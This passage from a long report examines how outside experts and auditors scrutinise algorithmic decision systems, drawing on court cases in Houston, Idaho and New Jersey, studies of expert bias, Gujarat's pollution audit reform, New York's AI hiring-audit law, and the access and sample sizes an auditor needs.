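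*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, sets out which claims could go to trial. The judge rejected the argument that the scores were too flawed to use, because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Rothstein had also agreed that good evidence linked the scores to teachers' effect on test results. But the judge let the claim of unfair procedure go ahead, because a teacher facing dismissal had no way to check the score for mistakes. The district had never checked SAS's calculations either. It would not correct an individual score, because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change every other teacher's result. Rothstein's failure to reproduce the scores therefore helped the teachers more than the faults Rothstein found in them.

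The district settled in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national teachers' union AFT. It also paid $237,000 towards the local union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). But the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and it is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to that decision.

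### The spreadsheet behind Idaho's care budgets

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities. Each year an assessor records each person's needs, and software uses them to set a budget. In 2011 and 2012 many budgets suddenly fell, some by more than 30%. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023) is an account by the residents' lawyer. When Eppink asked how the state had calculated the cuts, the state replied that the method was a trade secret. Thirteen people sued, and within weeks a federal judge ordered the state to disclose the method, which was a set of formulas in hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet.

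Eppink's team hired a statistician, a specialist in Medicaid budgets and an expert on developmental disability. Lawyers and paralegals worked more than 2,000 hours. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) reports that the state started with 3,512 records, but so many were wrong or incomplete that only 733, about one in five, went into the formula. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. State officials estimated that the tool gave up to 10% or 15% of people too little, but nobody had ever checked. When staff still reviewed budgets by hand, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People with good reason to complain were probably more likely to get a review, so 62% is not the error rate for everyone.

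Much of this evidence came from questioning the state's own analyst under oath. The experts probably helped the lawyers ask the right questions and understand the answers. The judge considered the investigation of the tool crucial and awarded $400,234 in lawyers' fees for the case up to that point. The award included only $481 in costs, which cannot have covered the experts. American civil rights law generally lets people who win a constitutional claim recover their lawyers' fees but not their experts' fees, so even a strong case may need a donor to pay for the expert.

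In March 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it, and the judge told the parties to work out a plan together rather than picking a side. A state manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly, but that its lawyers had advised it to stop testing and improving it until the lawsuit was over.

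### What came after the rulings

The order that stopped the Idaho cuts restored about $30 million a year, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The ACLU of Idaho's earlier *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* (2014) gave a much lower estimate. The $30 million is about 750 times what the experts cost, but they were not responsible for most of it. The judge had restored the budgets because the state's letters did not explain the cuts, long before ruling on the formula.

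The experts' work did more to bring about the order to replace the formula, and the replacement has gone badly. The state missed a deadline of June 2022. The publisher of its chosen assessment refused to let participants see the manual, which it sold for $130, and then stopped working with Idaho. The judge held the state in contempt of court in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) acknowledges that the state is back where it started. People can keep their older budget if it is higher, which protects them from the worst effects of the delay. But News From The States reports that a 2026 bill would cut payments to care providers by $21.8 million, partly because an earlier increase was meant for a budget tool that was never introduced.

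*Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) describes other wins that did not last. After a lawsuit ended Arkansas's use of its care algorithm, the state introduced a new assessment that found about 30% of participants ineligible, although neither the criteria nor people's conditions had changed. In Washington, DC, defence lawyers found that the research behind a tool for predicting violence by young offenders was weak. They persuaded one judge to ignore the tool in one case, but other judges kept using it.

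Oregon's case was quicker. A lawsuit revealed that the state had built a 30% cut in care hours into its assessment tool, and the state restored the hours when faced with the Idaho precedent. If the Idaho ruling depended on the experts in that case, they also helped people in Oregon who never paid for them.

The constitutional guarantee of fair procedure that decided the Houston and Idaho cases binds only public bodies, so employees of a private insurer could not have sued on the same ground.

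### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could find people guilty of benefit fraud without human review. One of its methods was to spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, the earnings come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have lied eight times. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

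The fully automatic findings continued until August 2015. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 of them, it found no fraud in 93%. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a claim by people it had wrongly accused.

An expert could have found the averaging error without the source code by comparing a few claimants' payslips with the agency's letters. But each claimant saw only the accusation against them. Many notices went to online accounts that people no longer checked, and the system could treat a missed reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The right to appeal did little for people who didn't know they had been accused. The agency might have ignored an expert too, but someone whose job was to compare claimants' cases could have spotted the pattern much earlier.

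### A defendant asks for the source code

Police arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Some DNA traces on a revolver and a ski mask were too weak or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics. Such programs calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed divided by the probability if a stranger did instead. The company's co-founder testified for the prosecution that the software linked Pickett to the gun.

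At a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough for a trial, the defence asked for the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Its expert, Nathaniel Adams, was a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of two similar programs. The trial judge refused the request, but three judges of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) and ordered access to the code under a confidentiality order.

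A defendant must first show a "particularized need" for the code. Judges consider how specific the request is, how far expert testimony supports it and how the court can protect the company's secrets. Pickett met this test with the help of Adams's detailed statement. A defendant without an expert would find this much harder, just as French staff committees struggle to show that a system will affect work before an expert has studied it.

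The judges pointed to earlier code reviews that had found errors in a breathalyser, in New York City's DNA software and in STRmix, a commercial rival of TrueAllele. Two weeks later, the maker of STRmix objected in *Incorrect comments relating to STRmix* by STRmix (2021) that several briefs in the case contained false information about its product. An error in code may also be too small to change any result that matters. The Pickett decision settled who could see TrueAllele's code and left open whether the program was accurate.

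Other judges have refused similar requests. In 2026 the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey accepted TrueAllele without disclosure of the code. According to the National Law Review, the prosecution cited 42 validation studies and a false-positive rate of 0.005%, and five unrelated programs had given a similar result. This is good evidence that the program works on the kinds of samples tested, but the New Jersey judges wanted an independent check that the software correctly carries out its method. Reading the code can reveal faults that appear only in unusual conditions, though tests on known samples are better at showing how often the program goes wrong.

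### Testing the conditions of one case

Rediet Abebe and colleagues propose robust adversarial testing as a method for the defence in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022). The defence chooses conditions that resemble those of the case and looks for the ones in which the software performs worst.

Suppose a DNA program makes 10 errors on 1,000 test samples, and the vendor reports an error rate of 1%. Twenty of those samples contain tiny amounts of DNA from three people, like the trace in the defendant's case, and the program gets six of them wrong. Its error rate on samples like that trace is 30%, so the jury can learn little about this defendant from the vendor's figure, even though it is accurate.

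Prosecutors can reply that the chosen samples are not similar enough to the trace, or that anyone who searches through enough small groups of samples will find one with bad results by chance. The defence can answer the second objection by choosing the conditions before it runs the test, or by repeating the test on new samples. This requires only a working copy of the program, which vendors may be more willing to provide than the code. The council's expert at the insurer could likewise test the scoring tool on difficult evening calls. But Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that obstacles in the American legal system may prevent defence lawyers from using their method.

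### The rules on machine-generated evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers TrueAllele's results when an expert presents them. It fits less well when a party offers a program's output without an expert.

A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same tests to such output, except output from simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual rulemaking procedure, it cannot take effect before December 2027. As of December 2026, federal courts therefore have no special rule on the reliability of machine-generated evidence, and state courts apply their own standards.

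Even if Rule 707 takes effect, it would not give the side challenging the evidence the code, a working copy of the software or money for an expert. A judge could apply the rule using only the vendor's own studies. It would help a defendant mainly because the side offering the evidence bears the burden of proof. In Shin's analysis, the burden is better placed there when one side holds most of the information.

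### When must the state pay for an expert?

In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give a poor defendant access to a competent psychiatrist if the defendant's sanity is likely to be a significant factor at trial. The psychiatrist must help evaluate, prepare and present the defence. But the court said that defendants have no constitutional right to choose the psychiatrist or to receive money to hire one.

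Courts have extended the principle to other kinds of experts, but unevenly. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court found no violation when a trial judge refused to provide fingerprint and firearms experts, because the defendant had offered little more than a general claim that they would help. In *McWilliams v. Dunn* (2017), it ruled that Alabama had not given a defendant enough help from a psychiatric expert, but did not decide whether the expert must work only for the defence.

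Even when a judge approves an expert, the defence can lack the money for a good one. Anthony Ray Hinton's lawyer in Alabama wrongly believed that the state would pay at most $1,000, and hired a firearms expert despite considering the expert inadequate. Hinton was convicted of two murders and spent nearly 30 years in prison before his release in 2015. The prosecution has its own laboratories, whose experts may favour their employer, and a weak defence expert can leave those experts' claims almost untested.

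DNA software makes Ake's test harder to meet, because a defendant has to explain what an expert might find in a program that nobody on the defence side has seen. Pickett's public defender could produce a specialist who had reviewed similar code, but a lawyer working alone in a small county may not know that such specialists exist. Ake covers only criminal cases, so it would not have helped the teachers in Houston or the residents in Idaho.

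### Do tests get algorithms withdrawn?

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms around the world. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, at least in some places, and most did so by choice. Withdrawals took much longer when a court or regulator ordered them.

Johnson and colleagues call large outside audits highly effective. For example, companies that later suspended sales of face recognition technology cited an audit of its racial and gender errors. In Missouri, nurses assessed 1,200 patients so that outsiders could estimate the effects of a proposed care formula. But publicity sometimes worked without a new test. Two weeks after a news story about a tool for screening reports of child abuse, Oregon's welfare department decided to drop the tool.

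Outsiders often lacked the access they needed to test these systems. They could not run tools that only social workers could use, and they often had no realistic data to test them with. Jordan's government refused to reveal which signs of poverty its system used to allocate cash aid, and the system was still running when the study ended.

The study doesn't show how often testing leads to withdrawal or how often secrecy prevents it. The researchers chose cases partly because they were well documented in public. A system that nobody managed to examine leaves fewer documents, so the sample probably includes too few cases where nobody got access. Someone could use the researchers' published annotations to count which withdrawals followed a test, but the count would describe those 40 campaigns rather than algorithms in general.

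### The cases nobody hears about

Houston and Idaho are famous because the challengers won. According to Amrein-Beardsley, federal challenges to value-added scores, including cases in Florida and Tennessee, had failed until the Houston ruling. Pickett's success is also unusual. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an account favourable to the vendor, counts more than 50 hearings on whether to admit TrueAllele. Cybergenetics has an interest in listing its victories, but its list records real ones, including a Missouri judge's refusal to order disclosure of the code.

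Many disputes never get as far as expert testimony in court. Eppink calls it "a lucky coincidence" that the Idaho residents found a legal aid lawyer with time for their case. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so no judge rules on any software used in them. An expert who examines a program and finds nothing wrong may tell only the defence lawyer, who has no reason to publish the result.

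Some successes also leave no published ruling. A prosecutor might drop a weak DNA result after reading the defence expert's report, or an agency might quietly restore one person's benefits to avoid a lawsuit. To work out a success rate, researchers would need to start with a list of requests for experts instead of published rulings. Public defenders' offices could supply one for criminal cases, because they keep records of the experts they ask for, the requests that judges refuse and how each case ends.

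## Do experts favour whoever pays them, and can a lay client tell a good one?

Most of the experts in these lawsuits worked for one side, so when two disagree, a judge may wonder how biased each is towards the client. Psychologists use the term adversarial allegiance for experts' tendency to reach findings that favour the side that hired them. This tendency is separate from competence, so a very good expert may still be partisan, and impartiality does not guarantee correct findings.

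### The same files, two different clients

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether experts favour the side that hires them by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The researchers offered free training in two common tests of how dangerous an offender is. In return, the participants came back three weeks later to score files for what they thought was a real case, at $100 a file. Each first spent 15 minutes with a lawyer. Half were told that the prosecution had hired them, and the other half that the defence had. Everyone scored the same three files, and some scored a fourth. Only four participants guessed that they were being deceived.

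On the Psychopathy Checklist, where a score of 30 or more is usually considered a sign of danger, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary variation should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. The effect was smaller on the other test, the Static-99R, which is more standardised.

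The largest effect size was d = 0.85, meaning that the two groups' average scores differed by 0.85 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

Both groups earned the same flat fee whatever they found, so experts can favour the side that hires them without a bribe or a bonus. Some may have hoped for more work, but a short talk with a lawyer may have been enough to sway them. UVA Health, part of Murrie's university, points out that not every expert showed the bias. Those who did probably did not know it. When the researchers sent participants the results, public employees thought private practitioners were the ones at risk, and older experts suspected younger ones. *Improving Criminal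 Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and trust willpower and introspection to correct it. An expert's sincere promise to be impartial is therefore weak evidence that they will be.

Nothing in the experiment suggests that the council's expert would be less inclined to favour their client than the insurer's. If part-timers score two points lower in a small sample of calls, the council's expert will be tempted to attribute the gap to bias, and the insurer's expert to noise. The experiment had no group working for a court, so it cannot show which side strayed further from a fair reading. It also gave everyone the same files, so it tested how experts interpret evidence but not whether partisans search harder for new evidence, which is their main advantage in Dewatripont and Tirole's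 model.

### Some experts choose a side first

Experts may also hold their views before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whether they would accept cases from the defence, the prosecution or the court. About two-thirds would work for any of the three, 9% would refuse only the prosecution, and none would refuse only the defence. That 9% supported the death penalty less, averaging 2.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.3 among those who would work for any of the three.

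Neal expects similar self-selection in other fields. In workplace AI, critics of monitoring may prefer to advise councils, while people who like the technology may prefer to work for vendors. A council that wants a sceptical expert can probably find one, but the chair of a conciliation committee should remember that the expert chose to work for that side.

A report can also be biased even if all its figures are correct. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, surveyed 109 experts who assess sex offenders. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred statistics that suggested low risk and high uncertainty, such as reoffending rates over only five years. The insurer's and the council's experts could bias their reports similarly by choosing which calls to test the scoring tool on. The two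 sides can limit this by agreeing beforehand which figures every report must include.

A recent German experiment found this kind of selective emphasis but no significant effect on final opinions. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes how 159 psychologists and psychology students read a summary of a child abuse case after each was told that the defence, the accuser's side or the court had hired them. Their ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more stress on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the accuser's side. The exercise was online and paid €5 or €7, so participants probably felt less loyalty than an expert with a real client would.

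### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they hire and pay. As safeguards, the rules already required an audit firm to leave a plant after three years, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of doing one properly, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

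Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the state regulator at 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
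- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, which the researchers call back-checks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Few other studies of scrutiny trace its effects from better fault-finding to changed behaviour and a better outcome.

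Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The result held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under one system with its audits under the other. The reform therefore made the same auditors more honest, rather than merely replacing bad ones with good ones. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from an organisation that promotes evaluation, notes that the regulator took part from the start and that the findings supported practical recommendations.

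### Who pays and who chooses?

The Gujarat trial changed who paid the auditors, who chose them, the size of the fee and the checks on their work all at once, so it cannot separate the effect of who pays from the effect of who chooses. Duflo and colleagues think that back-checks do little if a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor, and that random assignment does little if the fee does not cover the work. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself, but it comes from outside the randomised comparison.

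| Arrangement | Who chose the expert? | Who paid? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Nobody, since assignment was random | A central pool | About 80% fewer false readings |
| Murrie and colleagues' experiment | Nobody, but the experts believed one side had hired them | The researchers, at the same rate for both sides | Scores favoured the supposed client |
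| The council's expert | The council | The insurer | None of these studies tested it |

Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But a company that pays for its rating can usually switch agencies, so this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of being paid by the company from the effect of being chosen by it.

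Experts probably lean towards whoever instructs them and can decide whether to hire them again. An insurer that must pay a fixed fee and has no say in future appointments should have little influence over the expert, but it may have considerable influence if it can dispute the bill after reading the report.

Gujarat also complicates the case for letting councils pick their own experts, because its auditors improved when neither side picked them. But those auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants against legal limits. A randomly assigned expert might test an AI system just as well once somebody had specified the tests. Nobody had told the insurer to compare part-timers with full-timers, though, and an expert without loyalty to the employees might never think of it. The case for letting the council choose is therefore strongest when nobody has yet decided what to test.

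### New York lets employers hire the auditor

New York City's rules for AI hiring tools resemble the old Gujarat system. *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that largely decide whom an employer hires or promotes. Since July 2023, employers using such a tool have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't cover working hours, so an audit of the insurer's tool would not show whether it disadvantages part-timers.

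*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits were published in the law's first six months and that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" in *Null Compliance* (2024). An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or has decided that the law does not cover its tool.

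For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. Some were nearly worthless. One auditor tested a tool on fake applicants with randomly generated scores. The law also lets employers pool their data, so a company can rely on an audit that contains little or no data of its own.

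Missing data caused more trouble. In the example above, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the women's ratio would be 0.4 if the tool rejected them all and 1.4 if it advanced them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under such an extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

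These findings do not show that employers' auditors lied, and 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Auditors have less room to please a client when the law prescribes the calculation, but the rules still leave them to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). One auditor that awarded passes and failures had published no failures. Its clients might have been good, or those with bad results might have declined to publish, but nobody can tell without something like Gujarat's back-checks.

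### Who audits the auditors?

The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department could have consulted the city's technology office but did not. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

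Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells these audits, give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Some of the 17 problems concerned the auditor's independence. The operator told one test caller to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. The department blamed limited resources and accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full. It refused to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, even though applicants seldom know that a tool has rejected them. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

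The department has since become more active. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 note by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. It is too early to know how much of this effort will go into hiring tools.

### A small market with few standards

Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 audit firms, and the busiest three produced 56% of the reports. Almost every employer that published a second year's report kept the same auditor. Academics and statisticians can also advise a council, but a council that wants someone who has examined many commercial AI systems will mostly find firms that depend on employers and vendors for their income.

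One of the three is BABL AI. Lam, Davidovic and four colleagues (2024), who all list the firm as an affiliation, say in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that auditors have no agreed procedures and are "left to their own devices". Most results stay unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements, so a council usually cannot read an auditor's earlier work before hiring them. Lam and colleagues want standardised training, accreditation and at least partial publication. They would still count an auditor paid by the client as independent, provided there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

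Lam and colleagues mostly recommend that the company run the tests and the auditor verify them, because auditors may be poor judges of tests they ran themselves. This makes sense for checking compliance with a known standard. It would not help the insurer's council, because the insurer has not compared part-timers with full-timers, so the auditor would have no test to verify.

More firms are likely to enter the market as new laws require audits. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) examine the rules for large online platforms in the EU and Britain. They expect traditional audit firms to bring standardised methods, tight timetables and chains of subcontractors, which could displace more ambitious research. They base this forecast on the law and the firms' own publicity, and did not measure audit quality. If they are right, councils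 will have more firms to choose from but not necessarily more people willing to investigate an unusual question.

### Capture on the affected side

Council experts can have conflicts of interest too. A consultant who gets eight of every ten commissions through one union risks losing most of their work if they disappoint it. They have a reason to find faults if the union is campaigning against a system, and to find none if its leaders want a quick agreement. Any consultant paid by the day also gains from recommending further study. In Gujarat, auditors skewed their findings to suit clients who controlled their next job, and nothing suggests that consultants behave differently when the client is a union. But nobody seems to have measured how often union consultants do this.

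Representatives' interests may also differ from those of the people they represent. Suppose the insurer has 400 full-timers, who average 70 points, and 200 part-timers, who average 64, and divides a fixed bonus pool of €600,000 in proportion to scores. Removing the six-point gap would raise the average part-timer's bonus by about €59 and lower the average full-timer's by about €29. Because full-timers are the majority, councillors who want to be re-elected might prefer their expert to study something else. An expert who was completely loyal to the council would then be no help to the part-timers. A simple safeguard would be to let a minority of councillors, or employees by petition, add a question to the expert's instructions.

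The prospect of future work creates a different conflict. A council may need an AI expert for only a few days, while a vendor can offer a contract that renews every year. A young specialist might write a mild report for the council to impress the vendor. Councils could require experts to disclose their clients and to refuse work from the vendor concerned for, say, two years. But in such a small market, this would rule out many of the people who know the products best, and the fee would have to compensate the remaining experts for the work they turned down.

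### Why a lay client can be fooled

Qualifications are an imperfect guide to competence, even in psychology, which is an older profession than AI auditing. Otzipka and Volbert screened participants for knowledge of how psychologists assess credibility, using two multiple-choice questions about standard procedure. They excluded 78 people for wrong answers, while 164 others completed the study. Some of those excluded had degrees that should have covered the material. AI auditing has no established qualification, and French accreditation for staff committees' experts does not guarantee that a firm can analyse data.

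Without a good test of competence, clients judge experts by impressions. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, a review of research on jurors, finds that an expert's influence can depend on their appearance, their pay, how often they testify and how they present numbers. Councillors interviewing candidates are in a similar position, but they have no opposing lawyer to ask difficult questions.

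A weak expert can mislead the councillors without lying. Suppose human listeners rate 90% of the insurer's calls as acceptable, and an expert reports that the tool agrees with the listeners 90% of the time. A program that marked every call as acceptable would agree with them just as often. The councillors can catch this without knowing any statistics by asking how a useless tool would have scored, and a competent expert will have the answer ready.

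### What makes experts more reliable?

Telling experts to keep an open mind seems to achieve little. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, half of the participants used a grid to compare each piece of evidence with several competing explanations, a structured method from intelligence analysis. The method had no significant effect on their ratings or on the evidence they stressed. In earlier experiments that Otzipka and Volbert review, instructions to consider both sides did not remove allegiance, and prompts to consider alternative scenarios had at most a very small effect.

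Checking the work is more promising. A client needed no knowledge of chemistry to benefit from Gujarat's back-checks, because somebody else repeated the measurements. The checkers were engineering colleges that did not compete for the same audits, so they had little to gain from making an auditor look bad. Similarly, a union that paid for ten expert reports a year could have a second specialist rerun the main test in two of them, chosen at random after the reports were finished. Rerunning a test would catch wrong calculations and invented data. It would help less when experts disagree about which calls are comparable, because that question has no agreed answer.

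Publishing methods and results allows outside review but does not guarantee it. Researchers could find the random scores and missing applicants in New York because the audits were public, and the city took its list of 32 companies from work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. But some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and the review took six researchers more than a year. The reviewer's skill also matters, since one reviewer found one problem where another found 17.

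Courts in several countries also ask rival experts to write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree, or question them together. There seems to be little experimental evidence on whether this makes them more accurate, but it could make their disagreement easier to judge. In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, a joint statement would have shown which checklist items produced a six-point gap. At the insurer, the two experts might agree that part-timers score six points lower and disagree only about whether evening calls are harder. The committee's chair could settle that by having people listen to a sample of calls. A joint statement would not expose a mistake both experts had made, and an expert who dislikes conflict might drop a sound objection to reach agreement.

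## What access, money and powers does such an expert need?

Even an honest and competent expert can test only what the deployer or vendor makes available. The fee limits how much the expert can test, and a finding matters only if somebody has to respond to it. Access matters most, because money and legal powers are of little use to an expert with nothing to test.

### What each kind of access reveals

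Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe several kinds of access to an AI system. Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and read the outputs. White-box access extends to the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Outside-the-box access covers supporting material such as documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. In workplace cases, logs of real decisions are just as important, because they record what the system did to employees.

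| What the expert receives | What it could reveal at the insurer | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The vendor tested the tool only on daytime calls | Whether evening calls score lower |
| A working copy to query | A call scores lower once the expert adds background noise | How many real calls are noisy |
| Logs of real scores | Part-timers get more poor ratings | Whether the tool is unfair or evening calls are harder |
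| The model and its training data | The training recordings include few evening calls | What managers do with the scores |

Documents help the expert decide what to test. Casper and colleagues point out that documents can reveal shortcuts in development and show which tests the developer has already run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI companies, lists approval e-mails, request tickets and decision logs among the records an auditor may need. At the insurer, such records might show that, before the purchase, a team leader had warned about the evening shift.

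An expert cannot tell from documents alone how a finished model will behave. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, models built with the same training data or the same training method can differ greatly in accuracy and fairness. It therefore treats the ability to query the finished system as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Queries also let the expert test rare situations before the tool has affected anyone. But Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can try every possible input, so testing will miss some failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

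*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how far it could see into the model. In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between two groups' average results. More queries usually cut its error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. An auditor that saw only final answers could do no better than guess, and access to the model's inner layers helped most.

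The models in these two simulations had only five inputs each, so the exact figures will not carry over to a tool that scores phone calls. But the pattern makes sense, because more outputs help to measure a gap between groups, which is a property of the outputs, whereas a well-chosen false output looks like a real one. The insurer's council should therefore ask for logs and a working copy before it asks for the weights. The expert can use the copy to rescore calls from the logs, and any mismatch with the logged scores would suggest that the vendor had supplied a different version.

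Summary statistics are a poor substitute for logs because they can hide disparities in individual jobs. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4 million job applications from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. Overall, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the American rule of thumb of 0.8. An earlier study by the vendor had reported only overall figures. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, 10.6% of the jobs with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those jobs.

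They also used the vendor's models to calculate how every applicant would have done at every job, which they could not have worked out from the logs alone. Each applicant would have received at least one recommendation, although many had received none from the jobs they applied for.

### How likely is the expert to find a gap?

Suppose the insurer's tool tends to rate 20% of full-timers and 30% of part-timers poorly. In any one year the measured gap will differ from 10 points by chance, so the expert needs to know how large that chance variation is. With ratings for all 400 full-timers and 200 part-timers, the standard error of the gap is

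√(0.20 × 0.80/400 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

At the usual 5% level, the expert reports a difference only if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, here about 7.5 points. The true gap is 10/3.8 = 2.63 standard errors, which is 0.67 above the threshold. On a bell curve, this gives a 75% chance that the measured gap will be large enough to report. The same steps give the other rows.

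| Data | True share rated poorly | Standard error | Smallest gap the expert would report | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 employees | 20% and 30% | 3.8 points | 7.5 points | 75% |
| All 600 employees | 20% and 25% | 3.7 points | 7.2 points | 28% |
| 60 volunteers (40 full-time, 20 part-time) | 20% and 30% | 12.0 points | 23.6 points | 13% |
| Four such insurers, 2,400 employees | 20% and 25% | 1.8 points | 3.6 points | 78% |

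Bommasani and colleagues use a version of the test that pools the two groups to estimate the standard error. That version would raise these chances by one or two percentage points.

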